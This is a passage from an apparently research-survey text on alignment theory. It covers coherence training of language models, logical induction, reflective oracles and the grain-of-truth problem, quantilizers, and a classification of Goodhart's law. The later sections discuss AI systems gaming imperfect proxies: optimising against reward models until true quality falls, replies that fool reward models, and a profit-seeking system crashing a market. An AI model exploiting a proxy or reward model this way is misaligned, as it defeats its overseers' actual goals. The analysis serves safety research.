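In one part of the fourth experiment, the trader was a small neural network that had to learn which bets were worth making. Given four real opportunities and four decoys, without being told which were which, it learned to put 75% of its budget on the real ones. The model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the perfect trader. In the other part, Dragonevskiy applied the original method to the 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negation fell to zero, but the profit between formats fell by slightly less than the required half, and one run in four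 collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with adjusted settings were all stable, though Dragonevskiy treated these as exploratory.

The fifth experiment repeated the main result on Phi-3.5, a model from another family. The profit between formats halved, and accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.2%. The trained coherence mostly carried over to a phrasing of negation that training had not used.

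It also revealed a serious weakness in the measure. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave nearly all its answers with near certainty, even those about fictional things it had no information about. A trader has no guaranteed profit when answers are certain and consistent, so much of this model's apparent coherence was overconfidence. Certainty would also explain why the profits on mountains and rivers, at 0.43 and 0.48, were so close to the maximum of 0.5, since a trader wins almost the full amount when a model gives opposite answers in two formats, both with near certainty. The problem isn't inevitable, because SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from outside the Qwen family, gave much less confident answers about fictional things than about real ones.

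Dragonevskiy drew on logical induction, but only in a limited way. Dragonevskiy limits the number of statements in a bet, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limited the trader's running time. Dragonevskiy's traders also accept only bets that win in every possible case, the kind de Finetti described. A logical inductor has to withstand cleverer traders, such as one who buys underpriced bets on digits of π and may lose money for weeks before being proved right. The experiments use none of the theorems about logical inductors.

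### Whether trained systems approximate logical inductors

Supporters of logical induction expect practical learning systems to come close enough to the criterion for many of its theorems to apply to them, even if nobody borrows from the theory. If so, the theory could help people understand trained systems even though nobody can run the algorithm.

The logical induction criterion can't be tested directly, because it permits any prices on any finite number of days. But some of its theorems have simple finite versions. Suppose one trader buys a share in each of 1,000 sentences and another sells a share in each, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true. If a learner keeps both traders' profits to $10 or less, its average price must be within one cent of the proportion of sentences that are true. The theory of online learning, which studies algorithms that make a series of predictions and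 learn from the results, offers many guarantees of this sort. It is therefore plausible that real learners satisfy finite versions of the theorems about frequencies, but one could often reach the same conclusion without logical induction. This argument doesn't cover the theorems about self-trust, because their proofs use traders that reason about the program setting the prices.

A language model whose weights no longer change is a poor candidate for a logical inductor. If its probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 100%, they never will, and a trader can collect the difference every day forever, which the criterion forbids. The studies of language models found errors of this kind on some of the simplest bets. A model that is still learning could correct them, but those studies mostly tested models that had finished training.

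The other evidence is mixed. More accurate models tend to be more coherent, as expected if the claim is true. But a logical inductor gets all its good properties from a single criterion, and in the experiments these properties didn't reliably appear together. Paleka and colleagues improved results on some checks but not on the rest. Dragonevskiy's training on pairs of statements improved coherence on untrained chains of comparisons in all ten runs of the third experiment, but had no clear effect on statements joined by "and" in the second.

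A better test would continuously train a learner on a long stream of mathematical questions, such as what certain programs will output, with the answers arriving much later. The experimenters would choose a varied set of fast traders in advance. If the learner approximates the criterion, the traders' profits should level off as the stream gets longer. The experimenters could then check whether the learner has the properties that follow from the theorems, for example that its prices become accurate well before the answers arrive and that it can't foresee which way its own prices will move. Low trader profits would also have to predict these properties better than the learner's accuracy does, because otherwise the criterion would add nothing to the explanation.

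## Reflective oracles and the grain of truth problem

A logical inductor can assign reasonable probabilities to claims about its own future prices, but only approximately and in the long run. Reflective oracles solve a similar problem exactly, for agents that have to predict one another, but no program can fully implement such an oracle.

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. Each has the other's source code and unlimited time. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, they simulate each other forever, as programs can in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither ever chooses heads or tails.

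A device that correctly predicted every program's output would lead to a contradiction. If the first player were going to pick heads, the second would learn this and pick tails, but then the first would have learned that and picked tails too. Even a single program can cause a contradiction, by asking the device whether the program will output 1, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer is wrong, as in the liar's paradox.

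A halting oracle is a hypothetical device from computability theory that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't help here, because it can't in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle. Game theory avoids the problem by describing players separately from everything else in the game and letting them randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to model players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

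### An oracle that may toss a coin

Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A question to it consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It means "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?", and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may toss coins, and it may also consult the same oracle. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every M and p:

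The oracle returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. If it chooses at random, it chooses afresh each time a program queries it.

Let M be the program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

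- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. Then q is 1 and M never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. Then q is 0 and M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. With q = 1/2, everything is consistent.

So the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and M outputs 1 half the time. If a program does the same with a threshold of 0.3, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

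Some programs can run forever without outputting anything, so Fallenstein and colleagues also gave a version of the second condition that covers them. In this version, the oracle answers 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for any p below 0.3 and 0 for any p above 0.5. In between, it can give either answer, which in effect assigns an output to the runs that never stop.

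It isn't obvious that any oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once, because changing one answer changes the behaviour of every program that asks the question. The existence proof starts with two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. Any pair of tables determines which new pairs may follow it:

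- The new table of answers must fit the old table of programs. An answer is 1 where the program's listed probability is above p, 0 where it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 where the two are equal.
- The new table of programs moves each program forward by one step of its calculation. If the step is a coin toss, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two programs it could turn into. If the step is a question to the oracle, the average uses the oracle's listed odds. A program that stops gets the value of its output.

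A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if the pairs allowed to follow it include the pair itself. Such a pair is a fixed point of the kind in Kakutani's theorem. Because the tables are infinite, the proof uses Ky Fan's extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, but not how to find one.

### How players reach an equilibrium

An agent with access to the oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Suppose its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let u₁ and u₀ be the expected rewards from actions 1 and 0. The agent writes a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

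> (u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2.

If action 1 is worth 0.8 and action 0 is worth 0.6, this probability is 0.6. The agent queries the oracle on whether the probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. The oracle must return the better action, or may choose at random if the two are equally good. The agent never runs its opponent's code, so there is no endless chain of simulations.

Suppose the winner of Matching Pennies gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players, respectively, pick heads. The first player expects y from heads and 1 − y from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 (for heads) with probability y. The second player expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

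If y were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would make the first player pick heads, so x would be 1. The second player's comparison program would then never output 1, so the oracle's answer would make that player pick tails, and y would be 0. If y were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make y equal 1. So y must be 1/2. By a similar argument x is also 1/2, and the players are in the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle, since neither player's program includes a coin toss.

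Fallenstein and colleagues proved the general result that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium and that, for any Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads them to it. In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle therefore determines which one they play. Conversely, given a suitable finite set of questions, one can construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any method for finding equilibria will also find those answers.

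These agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium. They have better information about each other than FairBots do, but unlike FairBots, each one holds the other's behaviour fixed while comparing its own actions, as causal decision theory recommends. It therefore always finds that defecting raises its payoff by 1. Reflective oracles solve the problem of predicting an opponent who is predicting you, but they don't offer a new answer to the agenda's question of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

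### Learning to predict other learners

So far, the players have known exactly which programs they face. In practice, players usually have to learn about each other by observing each other's actions. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always plays a best response to them. If the beliefs fit the strategies the others use, the players eventually predict each other accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

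The beliefs fit if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give a positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Suppose this probability is 1/1,000 and the opponent's strategy is deterministic. Then the player's beliefs must give the opponent's whole sequence of moves a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the game lasts. The player can therefore give the opponent's actual move a probability of 90% or less in at most 65 rounds, because 66 such rounds would bring the sequence's probability down to 0.9⁶⁶ (about 0.00096) or lower.

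The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies such that players who consider those strategies possible still have best responses within the set. Small examples are easy to find. One, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. If you believe your opponent uses one of these, your best response is to cooperate until you think a defection is near and then defect, which is also a strategy in the set. But Leike and colleagues noted that if tit for tat is added, the best response may lie outside the set.

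The best response to a set of strategies is usually more complicated than any strategy in the set. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies thinks the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. A player who wants to match and has seen mostly heads will pick heads for certain, then switch to tails if tails become more common. Neither player is tossing a biased coin, so neither player's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

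*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) formalizes this difficulty as a theorem. In repeated Matching Pennies, for every deterministic strategy the first player might use, the second player has a strategy that beats it in every round. If the first player could learn to predict that winning strategy, it would foresee each loss and switch, so its original strategy wouldn't have been a best response. The original strategy can therefore be optimal only if the first player's beliefs effectively rule out the strategy that beats it. But the winning strategy is hardly any more complicated, since it can run the same calculation and pick the opposite side of the coin. A set of strategies that treats such simple variants alike will contain both if it contains one.

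Randomising doesn't avoid the problem. If a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might follow, and Nachbar assumed that the set contains at least one of those. The theorem also covers many other games, some only if players care little enough about the future. Nachbar proved a more general version in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved another impossibility theorem, which makes no assumptions about how the players learn. They considered games like Matching Pennies in which neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. If the players' tastes come from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so each player definitely picks heads or tails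 every time. They can't both have predicted correctly, because one of them would then have switched. Foster and Young proved that this also holds for players who plan ahead.

It may be possible to avoid Nachbar's theorem without an oracle. Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, showed that players can converge to equilibrium if they can learn to predict optimal play, even if they can't learn every strategy in the set. In many games, players can meet this weaker requirement while playing best responses.

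### A set that contains its own best responses

An ordinary program can't solve the grain of truth problem by considering every computable strategy. To do so, it would have to list the programs that always produce an answer, and no program can list exactly those. It could list all programs instead, but some of them would run forever without producing a move.

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to fill in the missing answers. For every program that may toss coins and consult the oracle, they searched for the value of p at which the oracle's answer changes from 1 to 0, starting at 1/2 and halving the range each time. They used that value as the program's probability of outputting 1, even if the program never stops. Every entry in the resulting list gives complete predictions, and the list includes all the ordinary computable predictors.

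The list also contains the two things a Bayesian player needs: its beliefs and a best response to them. The player's beliefs are a weighted average of everything on the list, and this average is itself on the list because a program with access to the oracle can calculate it. A program can also estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but no amount of precision will show that two actions are exactly equally good. The comparison program from the one-shot game solves this problem because the oracle always gives an answer, even if it has to choose at random. The best response is therefore on the list too.

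This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the theorem requires the set to include a deterministic counterpart for every random strategy, and this set doesn't. For example, one strategy queries the oracle in round t about the t-th program on the list and does the opposite of what that program does. If the program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic program is on the list, so none can be the strategy's counterpart.

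Foster and Young's theorem still holds for tastes drawn from a continuous range, but such tastes include values that no program can calculate, even with the oracle's help. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough to make them exactly indifferent between heads and tails, which is why they randomise. When a program never stops, the oracle assigns it an output, and these outputs affect the averages that players use to compare the two options. This account is consistent, but it is hard to see what would make real agents exactly indifferent.

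### What limit-computability adds

The 2015 proof did not establish how far reflective oracles are from being computable. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, so a program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's.

The program numbers all possible questions and builds a table of answers. At stage k, the table contains the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each of the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The program tests the table by running every program mentioned in those questions for k steps. It rejects the table if these runs already show a violation, for example if a program outputs 1 with probability above p but the table doesn't give 1 as the answer with probability 1. If the table passes, the program adds another question and refines the existing answers. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

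Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through these tables never reaches a dead end. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the program can return to any stage only finitely often, and every answer eventually stops changing.

If the search never has to go back again, the rounding error in each answer at stage k is at most 1/2ᵏ. But the search can't determine whether it will have to go back. An answer that has been stable for a trillion steps may still change from "yes" to "no" when some slow program finally outputs something.

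A better search couldn't fix this, because no program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers to a known accuracy. Suppose a program could calculate them to within 1/3. Another program could then estimate the oracle's answer to "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than 1/2?" and output the opposite. This second program doesn't toss coins or consult the oracle, so its output is certain. The oracle must therefore answer 0 or 1 with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. The program would then make that answer false, as in the liar's paradox.

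The search is also far too slow to be practical. At the tenth stage there are 1,025¹⁰ possible tables, or about 10³⁰, and those tables cover only ten questions. Leike and colleagues wrote that the ability to approximate the oracle suggests their result could lead to practical methods. The theorem is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that the oracle can be approximated in principle.

### When the players do not know the game

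Kalai and Lehrer's players know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues also considered players who have to learn the rules and may not know that other players exist. Such a player treats the game and the other players together as a single unknown environment, which responds to the player's actions with observations and rewards.

A Bayesian player can fail badly here, even if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose the first player in Matching Pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always picks heads. The first wins two thirds of the time and the second one third. The first could win every time by always picking heads, and the second could win every time by predicting the pattern and picking the opposite side. But suppose each player starts out almost certain that departing from its routine would mean never winning again. Neither player experiments, because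 even winning one third of the time is better than that, so neither sees any evidence that its belief is wrong.

A player can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, instead of averaging over all of them. For a while it acts as though that hypothesis were true, then it updates its beliefs and picks again. It will sometimes pick a hypothesis that favors leaving its routine, and will then find out what happens when it does. It must follow each hypothesis for long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, because some plans take many steps to produce reward.

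Leike and colleagues proved that if all the players use Thompson sampling over their list, then for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds for any computable game, and with the right oracle the strategies are limit-computable. The players may still have mistaken beliefs about situations that never come up, because they can't learn about them.

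Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the full proofs of these multiplayer results, which the conference paper omits. The thesis notes that the theorem doesn't imply that two such players will learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on the players' initial beliefs and on chance.

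### The 2025 correction

The 2016 paper was titled *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. Two of the four researchers on the 2025 paper, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, had co-written the 2016 paper.

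The gap concerned Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player to have beliefs about each opponent's strategy. Leike and colleagues had instead built a list of environments, each of which combines the opponents with the rest of the game. They stated that the theorem "immediately implies" convergence, but did not construct the matching set of strategies or prove that it meets the theorem's conditions. They also wrongly said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

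Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing set, which consists of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. Their main step was to construct a single strategy, ζ, that can stand for a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy π in the set, there is a positive constant c such that

> ζ gives any sequence of moves at least c times the probability that π gives it.

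This property limited the bad predictions in the earlier example, where c was 1/1,000. A player that expects its opponents to play ζ will therefore learn to predict any strategy in the set.

The hard part was showing that ζ is itself in the set. The usual way to give simpler programs more weight produces weights that add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Turning the weighted sum into proper probabilities for the next move requires dividing by the probability of the moves so far, and dividing by a number known only from below gives no reliable lower estimate of the result. Wyeth and colleagues had the program query the oracle about its own finished probabilities and divide by those instead. The program never has to run itself, so the calculation isn't circular.

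Because the set contains ζ, it also contains the best response to ζ, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In a computable repeated game, Bayesian players who expect each other to play ζ will eventually, with probability 1, play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising almost evenly. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise to do as well as possible.

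Wyeth and colleagues kept most of the 2016 results, including the theorems that some reflective oracle is limit-computable and that mutually optimal strategies exist when players know each other's programs, and the convergence result for players who use Thompson sampling in unknown games. They gave fuller proofs of many of these results. They also extended the oracle from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite number of possible outputs, and to players with different sets of actions. They could not simply have given each player a separate oracle, because the oracles would have had to answer questions about one another.

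Their version also requires, for Thompson sampling, that the player's initial weights add up to exactly 1, because otherwise the player might never manage to pick a hypothesis. The usual weights based on simplicity don't meet this condition, and Wyeth and colleagues couldn't see how to use the oracle to correct them.

This history is a useful reminder that peer review can miss errors. The 2016 paper appeared at a refereed conference, but it referred readers to the thesis for its proofs about several players, and the faulty claim was a short remark about someone else's theorem. The error affected the paper's solution to the grain of truth problem, though not its main theorem about Thompson sampling. The corrected solution came nine years later.

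### Sharing an oracle, and predicting oneself

All these theorems assume that every player consults the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because different reflective oracles can lead to different equilibria, so players who share one have already solved part of their coordination problem before the game starts. Wyeth and colleagues found the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but speculated that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

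It is easier to defend when an agent is predicting itself. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, considers every computable environment and searches all its possible future actions for the best plan. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions instead of searching. It picks the next action that looks best given its predictions of itself and its surroundings. Practical systems already do something similar when they train a model on the results of a computationally intensive search and then use that model to suggest moves.

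For this to work, the agent needs a grain of truth about its own strategy, meaning that its actual behaviour is among the possibilities it considers for itself. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example of a suitable set of strategies. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the set defined by a reflective oracle is suitable. They did not prove that the agent learns to act as well as AIXI does, because the existing argument also needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any set of strategies and environments.

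## Quantilizers and the classification of Goodhart's law

Players with a reflective oracle always take the action with the highest expected reward. This is a good idea only if the reward covers everything that matters. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Its profit is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its operators want. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they train a system against an imperfect score. Two simple pieces of work from MIRI's circle deal with proxies, and their later use is easier to trace than that of the harder theorems.

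### Choosing from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source of behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by their expected score on the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities from γ. With q = 0.01, this is roughly like sampling 10,000 plans that the person might try, keeping the 100 with the highest scores, and picking one of those at random. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

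Let c(a) be the harm that action a does and the proxy ignores. It can be any function that is never negative, and nobody needs to know what it is. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. No action's probability P(a) can therefore exceed γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the bound:

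> Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Suppose a person would choose a market-crashing plan one time in a million, and a crash does $1 billion of damage, so the person's expected cost is $1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses the person's choices as its base distribution would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, so its expected cost is at most $100,000. A maximizer would crash the market every time if the most profitable plan did so.

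Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee does better on the proxy. The bound has to hold for any harm, including the case where a single action does all of it, so no action may get more than 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer does best within that limit because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows until the total reaches 1.

The same argument limits errors in the proxy. If the proxy is off by 0.1 points on average for actions drawn from γ, it is off by at most 10 points on average for actions chosen with q = 0.01.

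### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if that distribution is dangerous. If a person would take a high-scoring catastrophic action once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would take it once in 100.

Taylor pointed out a related difficulty with ordinary actions whose effects are very good or very bad. Suppose half of people's actions eventually cause 10 units of harm each, through long chains of events, and the other half do 10 units of good. The effects cancel out on average, but c counts only the harm, which averages 5, so the bound for q = 0.01 is 500. This bound is useless because no action does more than 10 units of harm. The quantilizer may also lose the good effects that made the person's behaviour acceptable.

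Repeated use also weakens the bound. If a quantilizer makes k separate decisions, a sequence of actions can be up to (1/q)ᵏ times as likely as under the base distribution. For example, if each decision is between two equally likely actions and q = 1/2, the quantilizer always picks the one with the higher score. Over 20 decisions, it can be certain to produce a sequence that the base distribution would produce about once in a million times. The factor for expected harm stays at 1/q if the harms of separate actions simply add up, but not if actions are harmless individually and dangerous in combination. Ranking whole sequences in advance restores the 1/q bound, but the system then has to plan everything at the start.

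*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two more concerns about quantilizers. Lowering the fraction q seems to improve performance, perhaps until the quantilizer suddenly fails. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. MIRI had suggested that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so were bizarre under γ. But if people hand such decisions to optimising software at least one time in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so every time.

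### The best of n samples

Language-model developers often use best-of-n sampling, which has nearly the same guarantee. It draws n replies from a model and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. It can return a reply only if that reply is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the reply's base probability. So the expected cost is at most n times the base cost, by the same sum as before.

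Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore share a bound of 100, but they behave differently. The best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. On average, it ranks about 1% from the top, while the quantilizer's choice ranks 0.5% from the top. But best-of-100 needs only 100 samples and no estimate of where the top 1% begins.

The other common precaution is to penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original. Developers use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model.

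The likeness to quantilizers seems to be a coincidence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from a 2020 paper on summarisation, and cited Taylor only in a list of ways to reduce over-optimisation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, credited the KL penalty to the same summarisation paper and listed quantilizers as an alternative. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, traced the penalty to reinforcement-learning algorithms from 2015 onwards that limit how far each update can move a policy, and didn't cite Taylor. However, at least one project borrowed quantilization directly, by having a program imitate only the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy.

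A KL penalty doesn't give a quantilizer's guarantee either. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio (new probability / old probability) over the new model's replies. Suppose the original model gives a certain disastrous reply once in a billion times, and a retrained model gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The ratio for that reply is 10 million, but its logarithm is only about 16, and with a weight of 1% it adds only about 0.16 to the average. The last column of the table uses χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1.

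| Way of choosing a reply | Largest possible increase in a reply's probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 times | 4.6 | 99 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 49 |
| Disastrous reply 1% of the time | 10 million times | 0.15 | 100,000 |

A KL limit loose enough to allow the first two rows also allows the third. Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than exponentially. If errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, and be no more useful than the original.

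They also studied a system that picks at random from the actions whose score is above some threshold, which is a quantilizer, although they didn't call it one. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen actions back down to that of the base distribution, because nearly all of the very highest scores are due to error. So even a safe quantilizer can be useless when q is very small.

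Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for replies with extremely high scores but found little. A model that gave the highest-scoring reply they found 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13. The catastrophe may therefore be uncommon with present reward models, but they concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works.

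Laidlaw and colleagues recommended penalising χ² divergence instead. They assumed that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that usually arise under a base policy, and proved that the proxy score minus a suitable χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Their penalty compares the situations a system ends up in as well as its actions. This helps with repeated decisions, because a series of ordinary actions can lead to an unusual situation. The penalty did better than the standard one in RLHF and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. The χ² penalty is closer to Taylor's kind of guarantee than the KL penalty is, but it came from the reinforcement learning literature.

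### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any target that backfires. Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in a 2017 blog post, and Manheim and Garrabrant worked them out in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

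| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The essay with the top mark is partly a lucky essay |
| Extremal | Extreme scores lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | Wind speed changes with height in a different way above the atmosphere's boundary layer |
| Causal | Acting on the system breaks the link between proxy and goal | Many windmills in one place slow the wind they were built to catch |
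| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | In a popular story, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional kind has a simple formula. Suppose the true quality of a set of essays is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8, and the marker adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. The variances are 64 and 36. An essay's expected quality, given its mark, is

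> 50 + (mark − 50) × 64 / (64 + 36).

An essay marked 80 has an expected quality of 69.2. The marker is unbiased, but a mark of 80 is probably due in part to luck.

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that this effect is unavoidable because any inexact measure has it. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest of the four to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". Both are right, since the formula is Bayes' rule, and it stops the examiner from expecting 80 but doesn't make the essay any better. It can still change which essay to choose. If four markers gave another essay an average of 75, the variance of the error falls to 9 and the expected quality is 71.9, so the essay with the lower mark is the better choice.

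Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because a proxy can work well in every case anyone has checked. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" separates two kinds. In one, the learned relationship was always an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. A quantilizer offers some protection against both, since it limits how often the system can reach states that are rare under the base distribution.

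Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who is acting. If a teacher changes pupils' marks, the failure is causal when the teacher wants to know what the pupils have learned, and adversarial when a school board judges the teacher by those marks.

The paper gives a small model of each kind, but it has no theorem and describes itself as an attempt to categorise. Readers have no proof to check, as they do with Taylor's bound, so they can only judge whether the distinctions are useful.

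### How reward-model researchers used the classification

Gao and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed.

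It rose and then fell. One of their questions was what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score and a negative gold score. (Single questions are noisy, and the best of 30,000, about a pothole, was good again.) Averaged over many questions, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

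> best-of-n: d(α − βd)
>
> reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it for n up to 60,000, which is a real prediction. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

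They then considered the four kinds of failure in turn. They proved the regressional formula, including a version for small errors that need not be normally distributed. The formula implies that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In the experiments it fell, so there had to be another cause. They attributed most of the fall, and therefore the β term, to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, and the language model might then write answers longer than any in the training data. They inferred the regressional part from the difference between the proxy's slope and α. Causal failure would look much the same as regressional failure in these experiments, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure.

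This borrowing is substantive because the distinction ruled out an explanation. The evidence for matching α and β to particular kinds of Goodhart failure is weaker, because the match was an interpretation of curves the researchers had already fitted, and no experiment separated the kinds. Under their formula and some simplifying assumptions, training a fresh reward model in each of k rounds adds β d log k to the final gold score and leaves the α term unchanged. If the match is right, new data should therefore help with extremal failure but not with noise.

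The classification led indirectly to a theorem, since Kwa and colleagues later generalised a consequence of the regressional formula. They also noted that heavy optimisation should keep improving the result when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, yet Gao and colleagues had seen it decline. Their best explanation was that the errors aren't independent, and that replies which fool a reward model tend to be bad ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also found that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tails of the error distribution. Unlike Manheim and Garrabrant, who classified cases by cause, they did so by outcome, calling the law weak when further optimisation is merely useless and strong when it does harm.

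### Reward over-optimisation since 2025

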